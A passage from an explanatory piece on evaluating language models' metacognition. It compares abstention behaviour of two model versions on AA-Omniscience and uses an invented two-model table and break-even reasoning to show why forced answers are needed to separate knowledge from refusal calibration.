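A comparison of control should use models that know similar amounts. He and colleagues' two versions of the 30-billion-parameter model nearly meet this condition. On AA-Omniscience, the ordinary version was right on 18.2% of questions and the RLEC version on 20.0% when it had to answer. Under their scoring rule, the ordinary version averaged −0.20 and the RLEC version −0.02, largely because the RLEC version declined to answer more often.

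Without forced answers, totals can't even reveal how much a model knows. These two invented models have the same totals on 100 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 50, 20, 30 | 50, 20, 30 |
| Declined questions it would have got right | 20 | 0 |
| Share of its right answers withheld | 20 of 70 (29%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Share of its wrong answers withheld | 10 of 30 (33%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |

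Model A knows more than Model B, but its refusals are almost unrelated to its errors, while Model B withholds only wrong answers. Requiring both models to answer every question would reveal this difference. Determining whether Model A's monitoring or its control is at fault would also require a separate measure of its confidence, as with the learners who recalled 49% of the strings.

Some wrong answers may not reflect a fault in the model. The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so the break-even confidence is 50%. A perfectly calibrated model should therefore give an answer it considers 60% likely to be right, even though 40% of such answers will be wrong. Fable 5.2's 12% could include many answers of this kind, or many that it had good reason to withhold.
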